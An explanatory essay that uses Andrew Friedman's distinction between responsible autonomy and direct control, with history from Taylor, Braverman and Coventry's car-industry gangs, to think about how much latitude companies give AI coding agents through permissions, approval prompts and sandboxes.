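# Responsible autonomy and direct control: how much latitude to give AI agents, and for which tasks

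## Deciding how much a worker or an AI agent may do unsupervised

A software company that uses an AI agent to maintain its product has to decide which steps the agent may take on its own. Suppose a customer reports that invoices show the wrong tax. The agent can find and fix the fault in the code, change the database that holds the invoices, and release the new version to customers. A programmer can discard a bad fix made in a private copy of the code, but a bad change to the database may destroy records, and a bad release can affect every customer at once. The company could let the agent do all of this alone, make it stop before it changes the database, or have a programmer approve every command. Each stop takes up some of the time that the company was using the agent to save.

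Employers have been making such decisions about people for much longer. In 1977 the economist Andrew Friedman argued that employers keep authority over workers by giving some of them discretion and counting on their loyalty (responsible autonomy), and by supervising others closely (direct control). Friedman's article appeared in the first issue of *Capital & Class*, and Thompson (2010), in *The capitalist labour process*, counts it among the pieces that shaped the early debate about control at work.

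### How an agent acts, and where people can stop it

Researchers and companies do not agree on what an AI agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the loose use of the word in computer science back to the 1970s and compares two current company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasizes the language model inside the system, which directs its own process and tool use. Both fit a working definition of an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system.

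A tool is a function that the agent can call to fetch or send information. A language model by itself only produces text. To look up an invoice, it produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and arguments, such as which table to read. An ordinary program around the model runs the function and feeds the result back as text, which the model uses to produce its next call or its final answer. Fixing one bug may take dozens of these rounds. Because the surrounding program carries out every call, the company can use it to allow, refuse or delay any action.

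An agent's permissions are the tools, data and accounts open to it. The company might let its agent read and write the code but only read the customer database. Restricting the agent's account enforces this limit more reliably than a written instruction not to change the database, which the model may not follow. If the account has no write access, the database will reject the change whatever text the model produces.

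An approval prompt pauses the agent before chosen kinds of action, shows a person the proposed action, and waits for them to accept or reject it. A sandbox is an isolated environment, either a separate machine or a walled-off part of one, with copies of the files the agent needs and little or no connection to anything else. If the isolation holds, a destructive command there damages only the copies.

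The principle of least privilege, an older rule of computer security, can guide what an agent may access within its restricted environment. Under this rule, each program or user gets only the access its current task requires. An agent correcting a tax error needs the billing code and perhaps a few sample invoices, but it doesn't need the payroll system, however reliable the agent is. Because the rule bases access on the task regardless of how capable the program is, it conflicts a little with the idea of giving more capable agents more latitude.

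The company can combine these measures in many ways. It may give an agent write access to the database but require approval for every change, or give it very little access and let it work all night without asking for approval. Latitude here means both how much an agent may do and how much of that it may do without approval. People who use agents often cannot tell how much latitude they have given. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misjudged when they had to take over, and hesitated to give any instruction because they did not know how far the agent would go in carrying it out.

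### What an employer buys

Friedman worked within labour process theory. The term "labour process" comes from Karl Marx and means the activity by which people turn materials into something useful. Smith's *Rediscovery of the Labour Process* lists its elements as human labour, the object worked on, the tools and a purpose. The theory starts from a peculiarity of the employment contract. In a capitalist firm, the employer owns the materials, the tools and the finished product, but the ability to work remains part of the worker, and the employer can use it only by setting that person to work.

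Braverman (1974) writes in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that the worker sells "the power to labor over an agreed period of time", and the amount of labour is still open when the two sides agree. A firm can work out fairly well what a lathe will add to each product, but when it hires a machinist for a week, it knows the wage but not how much work it will get or how careful that work will be. Smith points out that the contract itself is open-ended, since the parties usually agree the wage in advance and leave the work to vary at the employer's direction.

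For a long time employers tried to avoid this problem by buying finished work. Merchants handed out cloth or metal to households and paid by the piece. In British coal mines a subcontractor known as a butty took on a stall and hired his own men, sometimes as many as 150. The employer had a definite cost per unit and didn't need to supervise anybody. But output was slow and irregular, materials disappeared, and quality varied. Braverman thought the greatest drawback was that the employer couldn't change how people did the work. Once workers came together under one roof, employers could fix the hours and rearrange the tasks, but they also had to make sure people worked during the hours they were paid for.

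Writers on the labour process call this gap between time bought and work obtained indeterminacy. Thompson argues that it creates a "control imperative". Employers need some system of management because markets alone cannot regulate what happens during the working day. The imperative does not determine which system they choose, which depends on competition and on relations between the employer and workers. Smith similarly argues that tight control over skilled and professional staff is expensive and can backfire, and that an employer may get more from them by appealing to professional values, career or trust.

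### Taylor and the separation of planning from doing

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor did not want to rely on workers' good will. As a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, he found that machinists deliberately held back their output, which was known as soldiering. He considered this rational, because employers cut the piece rate when output rose, so working harder brought little or no extra pay. A foreman also could not easily prove that the men were working slowly, because they knew much more about the work than he did. Taylor estimated that his machinists' combined knowledge and skill was ten times his own. It took him three years of fines, rate cuts and replacements to break their resistance.

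Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, called the best existing form of management "initiative and incentive". Its managers admitted that the workmen knew more than they did, let them choose the method, and offered promotion, better pay or personal consideration in return for their best efforts. Taylor thought managers rarely got those efforts. Under his own system, scientific management, the managers collect the workers' know-how, test it, reduce it to rules and plan every job at least a day ahead. In most cases the worker receives written instructions that specify what to do, how to do it and the exact time allowed. Workers who succeed earn a bonus of 30 to 100 per cent.

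Taylor's favourite illustration came from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where a gang of about 75 men loaded bars of pig iron, each weighing about 92 pounds, on to railway cars. They averaged 12½ tons per man per day. Taylor's team calculated that a first-class man could load 47 or 48. They picked one labourer, whom Taylor calls Schmidt, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift, when to walk and when to rest. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded 47½ tons on the first day and kept up the pace for three years, at $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. The figures come from a book Taylor wrote to win converts, and they describe selected men. He conceded that only about one in eight of the gang was physically capable of the task.

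The lathe is a more interesting case than the pig iron because a machinist had real decisions to make. Taylor identified twelve variables in cutting metal, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Over 26 years he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, and he condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then followed instructions drawn from the tests instead of their own experience.

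### Braverman's thesis

Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter, thought Taylor had said openly what managers in general wanted. People can imagine a piece of work before they do it, so one person can plan it and another can carry it out. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Managers gather the workers' knowledge and keep it to themselves, and can then dictate each step.

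Splitting up a job also lets employers pay less. Charles Babbage observed in 1832 that a workman who makes a whole product must have enough skill for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easier parts. An employer who splits up the job can pay for skill only where it is needed. Braverman concluded from these two motives, control and lower wages, that management under capitalism tends towards ever closer control and ever less skilled work, in offices as much as in factories.

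Braverman had little patience with employers who said they were giving discretion back. Around 1970, consultants were selling "job enrichment", which promised workers more variety and more say. Braverman thought it gave them the illusion of deciding, by letting them choose among alternatives that management had already fixed. Under one such plan, a bank in Indiana gave idle tellers other routine duties and cut its staff from 123 to 104. The management writer Peter Drucker had argued more persuasively in 1954 that planning and doing may be distinct parts of a job without belonging to different people. Braverman quoted this but was unimpressed, because Drucker went on to recommend only a little simple planning for the lowliest jobs.

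Scholars still dispute how much of Braverman's deskilling thesis holds. Braverman wrote that managers achieve full control "only within definite limits and unevenly among industries". In *Defending Marx and Braverman*, Carter cites this line against critics who accuse Braverman of proclaiming a uniform process. *The forces of production, lean production and management*, a reply to Carter, faults Braverman's reading of Marx but credits the research he inspired with documenting widespread deskilling. Smith finds that the thesis fits Britain and the United States better than some other countries, because national training systems shape how employers divide up work. Thompson rejects any imperative to deskill. He argues that employers want cheaper labour, and that they can sometimes get more out of it by moving into a line of business that needs greater skill.

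Braverman's argument looks weakest where it closely links control to loss of skill. Smith cites a 2013 review by Gallie, which found strong survey evidence that skills had risen, but no guarantee that employees gained influence over their work as a result. Thompson notes that the 2001 Skills Survey in Britain showed task autonomy falling most sharply among technical and professional employees. It seems that managers can reduce employees' discretion even when the work requires considerable skill.

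Friedman's article was a reply to Braverman. In *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, Cohen names Friedman as an early critic who charged that Braverman had described a single trend towards control and overlooked workers' resistance to it. If workers resist, close control has drawbacks, and an employer may do better by giving some of them more latitude.

### From workers to agents

The company with the coding agent can specify every step, as Taylor did, or let the agent choose its method. As agents complete longer tasks, stopping them at each step becomes less practical. One possible solution is to test what each agent can do and let the more capable ones do more without asking. Does this work, and how much can experience with managing workers help answer that?

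An employer and a company using an AI agent both hand over tasks without being able to foresee every decision involved, and both have to settle which decisions to keep for themselves. This narrow similarity makes it worth comparing agents to workers, though the comparison does not imply that agents are workers. Friedman wrote nothing about AI agents, and Braverman would probably have rejected the comparison altogether. He held that human labour power is in a category of its own, and that only someone who is master of other people's labour would confuse it with steam or a horse.

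## Responsible autonomy and direct control in Friedman's account

Friedman published his argument twice in 1977, in a short article in *Capital & Class* and in the book *Industry and Labour*. The book grew out of a commission to study Coventry, where he wanted to explain why a poor district persisted in an industrial city. He traced this to how managers dealt with workers who resisted them. Suzuki's (鈴木) *労働過程と管理者の戦略 (上)*, a Japanese study of managers' strategies in the labour process, reconstructs the argument from both texts with page references.

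Marx had treated workers' resistance chiefly as a force that might overthrow capitalism. Friedman was more interested in how managers adapted to that resistance and how their adaptations kept capitalism going. You Zhenglin (游, 2006) reads Friedman's book the same way in *管理控制与工人抗争*, a Chinese review of research on managerial control and workers' resistance.

### A commodity with a will of its own

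In Suzuki's reconstruction, Friedman's argument starts from two jobs that managers do at once. They coordinate the firm's activities, from the flow of materials to the sale of the product, and they exercise authority over its workers, which is the subject of Friedman's theory.

Marx called the money an employer spends on wages "variable capital" because the amount of value that labour adds to a product can vary, while a machine passes on a fixed amount. Friedman used the term to highlight two features of the ability to work. First, it is adaptable, so an employer can get more from workers than the contract specifies. A machinist may notice that a batch of castings is faulty, or work out how to run a new lathe before anyone has written instructions for it. Second, workers control this ability by their own will, which is independent of the employer's and often hostile to it. The same machinist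 can keep quiet about the castings, work slowly or go on strike.

An employer using responsible autonomy tries to get more than it had counted on by drawing on workers' adaptability, while one using direct control tries to limit variation in their work so that it gets at least what it planned for. Both aims make sense to an employer, who may well have both for the same worker on the same day.

### What managers do under each strategy

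Under responsible autonomy, top managers give individual workers or groups status, responsibility and some freedom to decide how to work. They supervise as little as possible and encourage workers to adapt to changing circumstances in ways that benefit the firm. They also try to win the workers' loyalty, since discretion does little for an employer if workers use it for ends other than the firm's. Friedman's examples include providing pleasant sports facilities, stirring up hostility against competing firms, and trying to win trade union leaders over to the firm's aims.

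Friedman thought that industrial psychologists and sociologists had developed the responsible autonomy strategy since the 1920s. They advised managers to make work interesting, match people to tasks, counsel the uncooperative and reward suggestions. They also favoured small teams that decided some things for themselves. But Friedman argued that these teams divided workers into competing groups, which made them less likely to support one another against management.

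Under direct control, managers give workers as little responsibility as they can. They watch workers closely, threaten them, leave planning to a few people and use pay incentives to keep everyone else to the plan. Taylor's scientific management is Friedman's clearest example, but he also included fines in nineteenth-century factories and criminal penalties for striking.

The state could support either strategy. In Britain it used spies and informers to enforce the laws against early unions. In the twentieth century, conciliation committees and the Labour Party helped draw union leaders into cooperation, which Friedman counted as support for responsible autonomy.

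### Being in charge and directing the work

Workers can have more discretion while their employer remains in charge. Friedman thought the word "control" caused confusion about this because people used it in two senses. *Responsible autonomy* (Abgeller, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) quotes his distinction. In the absolute sense, control identifies who is in charge. In the relative sense, it means "the degree of power people have to direct work".

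Friedman argued that managers in a capitalist firm always have absolute control, in that they are in charge, and that no participation scheme changes this. But changes in how people work can give workers more relative control, meaning more room to act on their own judgment. Under responsible autonomy, managers give up some relative control to keep absolute control. If workers identify with the firm's competitive aims, managers can leave many decisions to them without losing overall authority.

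Similarly, if the company lets the coding agent choose how to correct the tax error, it gives up some control over the details. But it remains in charge as long as it can inspect the result, discard it and withdraw the agent's access.

Later writers kept the distinction under other names. In 1986, P. K. Edwards distinguished "detailed control" over particular tasks from "general control", which means securing workers' consent to the employer's overall aims. Abgeller and colleagues also cite 2001 research by Geary and Dobbins, which suggests that managers may strengthen their general control by giving workers control over the details. According to other studies they cite, discretion may make workers more self-disciplined if it serves some of their own interests and they know clearly what output managers expect.

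Friedman did not think that being in charge left managers free to organise production however they liked. Capitalist production constrains them too.

### The limits of direct control

You Zhenglin points out that Friedman's two strategies resemble two earlier pairs of ideas, which Friedman did not acknowledge. The management writer Douglas McGregor had contrasted Theory X, which assumes that people need pushing, with Theory Y, which assumes they can direct themselves. Alan Fox had contrasted low-trust and high-trust relations at work. You Zhenglin thinks Friedman differed from both because he saw a contradiction inside each strategy and understood how hard it was to change from one to the other.

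The contradiction arises because managers want steady, high profits, and to get them they need authority over people who keep wills of their own. Managers who use direct control treat these people as machines, while those who use responsible autonomy treat them as if they had never sold their labour and the firm's goals were their own. Both assumptions are false, so each strategy works only up to a point.

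Direct control is expensive. Managers have to pay for machinery and for dividing up the work, and then keep paying staff to plan and supervise it. Direct control makes most sense in a large firm with steady demand, settled technology and few organised workers. Friedman thought it was no coincidence that Taylorism appeared in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, during the country's largest wave of company mergers.

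Direct control also provokes resistance. Workers lose interest and grow discontented as their tasks become monotonous, and they find it easier to sympathise with one another as their jobs become more alike. An employer can ignore this if deskilling has gone far enough that new recruits can replace anyone who objects. Otherwise, sabotage and resignations increase.

Friedman argued that pay incentives such as Taylor's bonuses would gradually become less effective, because an extra pound matters less to workers as they grow richer. The bonuses also depended on a division between "first-class" workers and the rest. If everybody could reach the first-class standard, the firm would have to cut the rate, and rate cuts were the reason Taylor's machinists had held back their output in the first place. If the two groups joined forces, the scheme would collapse.

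Finally, an employer who relies on direct control loses the adaptability that makes labour valuable. When a firm brings in new machines, the planners don't know everything that can go wrong, so managers need workers to use their judgment and show some goodwill. Workers whom managers have treated like machines may have little goodwill.

### The limits of responsible autonomy

Responsible autonomy makes the conflict of interest between workers and employers less visible but doesn't remove it. Workers behave as though their work reflected their own needs and abilities. The employer can afford to encourage this while sales are good. When sales fall, managers need to cut wages or jobs, and workers can see again that the firm's purpose is profit.

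Thompson gives a reason to think this problem has become more common. He argues that firms now restructure almost continually to satisfy capital markets, and that managers often cannot protect even their core workers or keep their local bargains. Friedman thought responsible autonomy needed job security, so a manager who cannot promise it has less to offer in return for loyalty, even in a good year.

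According to Suzuki, Hugh Willmott, another labour process writer, objected to Friedman's premise that freedom and independence are natural properties of human labour, arguing that society produces them. The debate over how to study workers' subjectivity continued for years. Friedman's *Strawmanning and Labour Process Analysis* (2004), a response to an article by O'Doherty and Willmott, sorts straw-man arguments into four types and offers concepts that build on earlier work about subjectivity. Willmott and O'Doherty replied in *Avoiding debate and the immobilization of labour process study* (2009), subtitled "Strawmanning or Friedmanning?".

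Willmott's objection weakens Friedman's philosophy more than his account of management. Even if society produces people's independence, they already have it when they arrive at work, and managers have to deal with it. The objection matters more for claims about every period or every kind of worker, because a different society might produce different wills.

### Why managers cannot switch quickly

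Friedman argued that switching between responsible autonomy and direct control is slow and costly, so managers cannot easily avoid these limits by using the first in good years and the second in bad ones. Direct control needs clear lines of authority and many white-collar staff. Responsible autonomy needs job security and an elaborate effort to persuade workers and their union leaders that they share the firm's aims. A firm that switches has to hire or dismiss staff, build up or abandon that effort, and change both the pay system and the organisation of work, all of which interrupts production.

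Workers who suddenly lose their discretion are likely to resist fiercely, while a firm that suddenly gives workers discretion after years of close instruction has serious trouble coordinating them. You Zhenglin explains that neither problem would arise if managers' assumptions were true, because machines would not resist a change of regime and workers who really shared the managers' goals would need little coordination after one.

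Each strategy also makes a firm inflexible in everyday matters. Under direct control, somebody has to plan and explain every new task, so managers find it hard to move workers between plants or to adjust working methods when a machine breaks down or customers want something different. Under responsible autonomy, workers can adjust more easily, but managers find it hard to dismiss them or to replace their skills with machinery.

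Friedman thought managers dealt with this by dividing the workforce into central workers, who received responsible autonomy, and peripheral workers, whom they controlled directly. So managers usually used both strategies at the same time.

### Are there only two strategies?

Littler, who also wrote on the labour process, complained that Friedman had reduced management to a "simple dichotomy". In 1990 Friedman replied that the two strategies correspond to a basic tension in any class society, where those in charge need people's cooperation but also need to make them do things they don't want to do. On this view, any new technique a manager finds will still be a way of gaining cooperation or compelling effort.

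Friedman's 1977 book describes responsible autonomy and direct control as two directions in which managers can move, with many possible positions in between. In later replies he called them the ends of a continuum. A firm's actual policy always lies somewhere between the two and changes over time. Ford's British plants, for instance, moved towards responsible autonomy in the 1940s and towards direct control in the 1960s and 1970s.

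In *Management Strategies, Market Conditions and the Labour Process*, Friedman (1984) chose the word "strategy" to leave room for managers' decisions. He criticised treating the organisation of work, or the likelihood of strikes, as a simple result of technology. He argued that economists who did discuss a firm's choices usually set up the problem so that only one choice was possible. In the textbook case, known costs and the wish to maximise profit already determine how much the firm will produce. In Friedman's account, managers have no single best method, and they can pursue inconsistent policies or misjudge what their workers will accept.

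Some critics also asked why labour should be central to a manager's strategy when managers spend much of their time on markets and technology. Friedman admitted that managers had other concerns, but answered that a firm's existing relations with its workers often limit what it can do about markets or technology, and affect the results when it acts. Suzuki broadly agrees, but allows that firms sometimes choose a market or a technology without thinking about labour control.

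Wood and Kelly made a more damaging criticism in 1982, that Friedman had put very different practices under each heading. Responsible autonomy could mean real discretion over the job, counselling and competitions between groups, or simply better pay and job security. Direct control could mean Taylor's whole system or any attempt to limit the variability of labour. A worker with a secure, well-paid job but no say in how to do it would have responsible autonomy under one description but not under another.

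Friedman drew a fine distinction between two kinds of piecework. He saw responsible autonomy where workers received a price for each piece and managers did not time the work closely, and direct control where managers set a measured time for each piece and paid a bonus for beating it. The difference is real, because measurement gives managers knowledge they can use against workers. But someone who knew only that a factory paid by output could not tell which strategy it was following.

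Friedman replied to similar critics that Taylorism was just one type of direct control, and that he had singled it out because Taylor stated his aims so clearly. Suzuki objects that this doesn't explain what Taylor's slide rules have in common with nineteenth-century laws against unions, apart from restricting workers. Suzuki also finds that Friedman sometimes describes managers as "loosening" direct control and sometimes as switching between strategies, but gives no test for telling the two apart.

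### The missing history

Thompson objected in *The Nature of Work* (1983) that if managers can use either strategy at any time, Friedman's theory does not explain how control has developed. Suzuki and You Zhenglin repeat the objection and contrast Friedman with Richard Edwards, whose *Contested Terrain* (1979) divides American history into stages. In Edwards's account, owners and foremen first controlled workers in person. Large firms later built control into their machinery and, after the Second World War, into company rules, with set procedures for judging, rewarding and disciplining staff.

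Suzuki's version of the objection is that what counts as each of Friedman's poles changes over time. In the early nineteenth century, an employer who wanted maximum direct control could rely on the criminal law. A century later, an employer with the same aim would have had workers timed with a stopwatch. Saying that both moved "towards direct control" is accurate but omits most of what their workers would have noticed.

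Friedman argued that managers tend towards responsible autonomy when demand for the product is high, labour is scarce, competition is mild, the firm has monopoly power and workers resist strongly, and towards direct control under the opposite conditions. Suzuki thinks resistance plays a special part, because Friedman held that market conditions affect strategy through the struggle between workers and managers. Braverman's theory gives these conditions little weight.

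Suzuki also finds the beginnings of a theory of stages in the book. Friedman argued that responsible autonomy became more effective as large firms gained monopoly power, for several reasons:

- Firms with less competition could afford to experiment and to make concessions.
- Semi-skilled workers had begun to organise, and harsh punishment now risked stopping production.
- Taylorism had concentrated knowledge in small groups of technical staff, whom firms could not easily lose.
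- Firms increasingly promoted from within and settled disputes through formal procedures, which sheltered their employees from the competition of the unemployed.

The third reason is somewhat ironic, since it means that direct control of many workers created a need for responsible autonomy among a few others. Suzuki suggests that Friedman should have described the typical form of control in each period and then used his two directions to describe movements away from it. That seems right, and it would have required little change to his account.

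In the historical part of his theory, Friedman expected a gradual shift towards responsible autonomy, but Abgeller and colleagues write that this shift did not spread widely. This counts against reading the theory as a story of progress towards trust, but it does not refute his list of conditions, because those conditions changed too.

### When the dimensions disagree

In 1990 Friedman divided managerial strategy into four dimensions: the organisation of tasks, the structure of control, labour market relations such as hiring and job security, and relations among workers. This answered Wood and Kelly better than the continuum had, since it allowed for the variety they had found. It also created a new difficulty, because a firm may move towards responsible autonomy on one dimension and towards direct control on another.

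British car firms did something like this in the 1960s. Friedman argued that they had relied on responsible autonomy in the 1940s and early 1950s and then turned to direct control. As evidence, he cited the introduction of work measurement, the loss of surplus jobs and the end of an agreement that had given shop stewards (the unions' workplace representatives) a benchmark for wage claims.

Suzuki compares this with the Japanese scholar Makoto Kumazawa's account of the productivity agreements of the time, in which workers accepted harder work or new practices in return for higher pay. British employers and unions signed 4,091 of these agreements between 1967 and the end of 1969, covering 8.2 million workers. The agreements replaced piece rates with graded hourly pay based on time study and job analysis, and let managers rearrange jobs across boundaries that workers had defended. The evidence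 to this point supports Friedman's account.

But the change seems to have been only partly a switch to direct control. The agreements' supporters hoped that workers would come to share the company's aims and keep cooperating with changes that raised efficiency. Firms were to fill more posts by promotion from within, which gave workers a reason to build a career there. On Friedman's dimensions, the organisation of tasks moved towards direct control while labour market relations moved towards responsible autonomy. Suzuki adds that the car firms' central workers kept their job security, their disputes procedures and the authority managers had delegated to them.

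The earlier period has the opposite problem. Friedman treated moving production lines, which spread through the British car industry in the 1920s and 1930s, as a form of direct control. Firms still used these lines in the 1940s and were adding automatic machinery to them. Suzuki reasonably asks why the period should then count as one of responsible autonomy.

The workers' reactions fit the theory rather better. At the car maker Rootes, they refused to work until managers withdrew new output standards and restored the old time allowances. British Leyland's workers accepted hourly pay and work study, but made the firm negotiate over output standards and staffing. Ford's workers responded with sabotage, overtime bans and unofficial strikes. Friedman predicted this kind of trouble when managers abruptly take back discretion, and his prediction holds even if the firms changed only some of their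 practices.

Remote work during the coronavirus pandemic mixed the two strategies in another way. In May 2020, Abgeller and colleagues interviewed 30 professionals in Britain who had to work from home, and spoke to 21 of them again a year later. Many had more freedom to organise their day, but they also worked more intensely and found it harder to separate work from home life. Many still thought the trade-off acceptable, especially where they and their manager trusted each other. Online systems also gave managers new ways to watch them, and people made a point of showing colleagues and managers that they were online. The organisation of tasks had moved towards responsible autonomy, while parts of the control structure had moved towards direct control.

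The study is small and covers fairly privileged workers, so it cannot show how common this mixture was. But it complicates Friedman's explanation of where discretion comes from. These employers granted more of it because the government had sent everyone home, not because they had planned to or because their workers had forced them to.

Friedman's terms are most useful for describing one practice at a time. If a writer applies them to a whole firm without saying which dimension has changed, they can obscure as much as they explain. A single label for an AI agent's latitude has the same weakness, because a company can change the agent's permissions and its autonomy separately.

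## Which workers were given discretion, and why

Friedman associated discretion with central workers and supervision with peripheral workers. In Suzuki's reconstruction, central workers are the people whom top managers consider essential to keeping profits high, and skill is only one way of becoming essential. Peripheral workers are people whom managers can easily lay off and replace, and they usually earn less. Friedman is often summarized more narrowly, as saying that skilled workers get discretion and unskilled workers get supervision. Abgeller and colleagues, for instance, describe the people most likely to experience responsible autonomy as "central skilled workers".

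### What makes a worker central

Managers may depend on a worker's skill or knowledge. A toolmaker who can make the dies for a new car body is hard to replace at short notice. Managers may also depend on workers who resist strongly, because a group that can stop the assembly line can cost the firm a lot even if each member learned the job in a week. Friedman's last reason for calling workers central is that they help top managers direct everyone else. A supervisor can therefore be central while knowing less about the work than the people on the shop floor. Friedman counted well-paid central workers as part of the working class, except those who owed their position to helping managers control others.

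British engineering between the wars shows why Friedman treated resistance separately from skill. Suzuki quotes figures from Kumazawa in which the skilled share of the workforce fell from 60 per cent in 1914 to 32 per cent in 1933, while the semi-skilled share rose from 20 to 57 per cent. Some semi-skilled workers were on their way to a skilled trade, but others were tied to one machine. Friedman thought that semi-skilled workers who organised pushed managers towards concessions and agreed procedures. If discretion depended only on skill, managers should have tightened control over such a workforce instead.

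Kumazawa's work also gives a reason to doubt this. Only a minority of semi-skilled workers joined the general unions, and most looked for promotion and higher piecework earnings inside the firm. Managers may have made some concessions to keep ambitious workers rather than to appease rebellious ones.

The theory is also hard to refute because it offers three grounds for giving workers discretion. If a group with little skill receives discretion, a writer can always say afterwards that managers must have feared the group. That explanation needs separate evidence, such as a record of strikes or an estimate of how long training replacements would take.

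### How layoffs and job grades keep the groups apart

Responsible autonomy needs job security, which a firm finds hard to promise when its sales rise and fall. Friedman argued that firms promise it to some workers by making other workers' jobs less secure. When a car maker sells fewer cars, it lays off peripheral workers first, so central workers keep their jobs and can go on believing that the firm's interests are their own. After the layoffs, the remaining peripheral workers know that unemployed people would take their places, so managers can supervise them closely and pay them little without much fear of a strike.

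This arrangement also gives managers power over the central group. A firm that can easily hire workers without privileges can gradually reduce the central group's privileges. During a dispute with one group, it may be able to keep production going with another.

Friedman thought that large firms made the division more permanent by grading jobs before choosing people to fill them. For central jobs, they demanded more education than the work required, and they set up management and research departments that only native-born white men could enter. They filled the lower grades, which had low pay, low status and few entry requirements, with people who already faced discrimination because of their sex, race or nationality.

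If a firm keeps a woman on simple work, she never gets the chance to learn the skills that might earn her more discretion. Even where skilled workers have more discretion, the firm's earlier decision about who could enter which job may explain both their skill and their discretion.

Subcontracting extends the pattern from workers to firms. *Centre-Periphery Patterns in the U.K. Car Industry*, a chapter of Friedman's book (1977), describes the division between central and peripheral workers as more noticeable between car firms than within them. A large firm can squeeze its small suppliers when demand falls and so avoid laying off its own central workers. Suppliers have fewer central workers, and the rest of their workers are dispensable to the supplier, which is itself dispensable to the large firm. These peripheral workers lose their jobs first in a recession, which protects the best-organised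 workers in the large firms.

According to Suzuki, Friedman thought this also explained why large firms did not simply buy their subcontractors. After a takeover, the subcontractor's workers would demand the same wages and conditions as their new colleagues. A machinist at a supplier could be as skilled as one at the car maker and still be cheaper to employ and easier to dismiss.

### The Coventry gangs

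Coventry was Friedman's main twentieth-century case. The city made bicycles and motorcycles before it made cars, and for seventy-five years it was the fastest-growing and richest major city in Great Britain. *Hillfields, Coventry and the Car Industry* (Friedman, 1977) attributes this to the central position of its workers, who worked for powerful firms in growing industries. Those firms could afford to use responsible autonomy towards most of their workers, not just a few craftsmen.

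The best-known form of discretion in the city was the gang system, which lasted in the car industry from before the Second World War until the 1960s. A gang was a group of workers who agreed with the firm to produce a certain output and then organised the work themselves. *Shop Floor Democracy in Action* (Rayton, 1972), a first-hand account written under a pen name, describes how the fitters at Armstrong Whitworth, an aircraft factory, started their gangs in 1936.

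All-metal aircraft were new, and almost every job raised problems that nobody had solved before. The firm paid each man by the piece, so its rate-fixers had to time or estimate thousands of jobs to set a price for each. There were too few rate-fixers, and Rayton recalls that the men spent more time arguing about prices than working. During a furious row, he told the superintendent to put the whole shop on gang work and let the men run the job. The superintendent persuaded the managers to try it.

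The men worked out how many people each gang needed, moved the benches as they liked and gave each job to whoever could do it best. They elected a ganger, who kept track of the money and made sure that tools, materials and drawings arrived on time. Each week the wages office sent the gang a single statement of its earnings, which every member could read. The members shared the money according to hours worked, regardless of skill, so a man who deciphered a difficult drawing for a colleague lost no pay.

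The managers at first insisted on appointing the ganger. The men refused because they thought he would become a boss, and Rayton believed this refusal was the key to the system's success. The firm's unwritten contract was with the gang as a whole, and gangers could come and go. A butty in the coal mines had hired his own men, but a ganger answered to the men who had elected him and could vote him out during a meal break.

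Foremen lost the power to sack people and instead supplied information and materials. Supervision continued within the gangs. The men watched the ganger to make sure he booked their money properly, the ganger checked that each of them earned his share, and they all watched one another. When some gangers later became secretive and seemed to favour management, the gangs elected stewards to question them. A few men disliked the arrangement and moved to other shops on ordinary piecework.

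Rayton was an advocate, writing more than thirty years later for a movement that promoted common ownership of industry. He called these gangs a labour elite of craftsmen, but his account of the firm's earlier history is evidence against the view that skill earns discretion. In the late 1920s the firm let eight boys work as a gang, making clips to hold cables and pipes. The boys did well enough that officials worried they were earning too much. When the workshop's skilled craftsmen asked for gangs of their own, managers declined because they feared a dangerous precedent, and the slump of 1930–31 ended the discussion.

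So the firm first gave discretion to boys while refusing it to craftsmen, and a few years later gave it to craftsmen too. The craftsmen's skill can hardly explain the change. By 1936 the firm badly needed aircraft and could no longer price the work job by job.

### What kept the system going

After the Second World War, the car and aircraft firms could sell nearly everything they made, and labour was scarce. *Shop-floor bargaining and the struggle for job control* (Richardson, Stewart and Danford, 2011) explains that piecework had suited employers between the wars, when unions were weak, but in the boom it gave shop stewards something to bargain over every day. This was because managers feared losing business to a rival if they let a plant stand idle.

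Custom strengthened the workers' position. Once a rate-fixer and a worker had agreed the price of a job, the firm could not change it unless the product or the method changed. Stewards in different plants shared information through unofficial committees, and they often understood production better than their plants' managers. Managers put up with these informal arrangements partly because they needed to settle local problems quickly.

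The firms' market power also helped. Friedman (1977), in *Monopoly Capitalism*, noted that stronger firms could delay buying new machinery until it had proved profitable. A weaker firm with equally skilled workers would have been less able to wait or make concessions.

### The return to measured work

By the late 1960s growth had slowed and unemployment was rising. Car firms replaced piecework with measured day work, under which workers received a regular weekly wage and had to meet standard times set by work-study engineers. Richardson and colleagues broadly agree with Friedman that this was a turn to direct control, but they stress that the change was uneven and that workers kept resisting afterwards.

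Their comparison with aerospace is useful because aerospace needed more skilled workers than car making did. If skill protected discretion, aerospace workers should have kept theirs. Workers at the Rolls-Royce engine plant in Bristol held out for some time. In January 1975 the managing director complained that he had not had a working day free of industrial action since his appointment. But most other Rolls-Royce plants had already accepted measured day work, and the Bristol workers' pay was falling behind. That spring they agreed to give up piecework, which covered about a sixth of the workforce, and the new wage structure raised their pay back to second place among the company's plants.

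The workers gave up this discretion as part of a deal that raised their pay. Some stewards had already preferred to be paid by time because piecework kept them in constant individual disputes. Discretion over the pace of work had also benefited confident workers more than timid ones. At one aircraft company, a good bargainer could earn £140 or £150 when the shop's average was £100.

Suzuki's objection that assembly lines ran throughout the supposed period of responsible autonomy applies to the gangs too. One possible reply is that a line fixes the order and pace of the work, but workers can still decide who does which job and bargain over the price. If so, the gangs could have coexisted with the lines, with discretion over some decisions and almost none over others.

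Friedman noted that the car firms' automatic machinery caused no unemployment in the first ten years after the war because demand for cars kept growing. It began to cause unemployment around 1956, when demand no longer protected workers' jobs.

### Losing central status

Friedman (1977), in *Long-run Patterns for Industries and Areas*, argued that capitalist societies always have a centre and a periphery, but the groups at the centre keep changing. This had happened in Coventry before the city made cars. Its silk-ribbon weavers had prospered for about a century, working in small groups on looms that most of them owned. Then, by Rayton's account, free trade let in cheap ribbons from the Continent, and thousands of weavers burned their looms and emigrated. Employers and merchants no longer needed the weavers' skill, though it had not declined.

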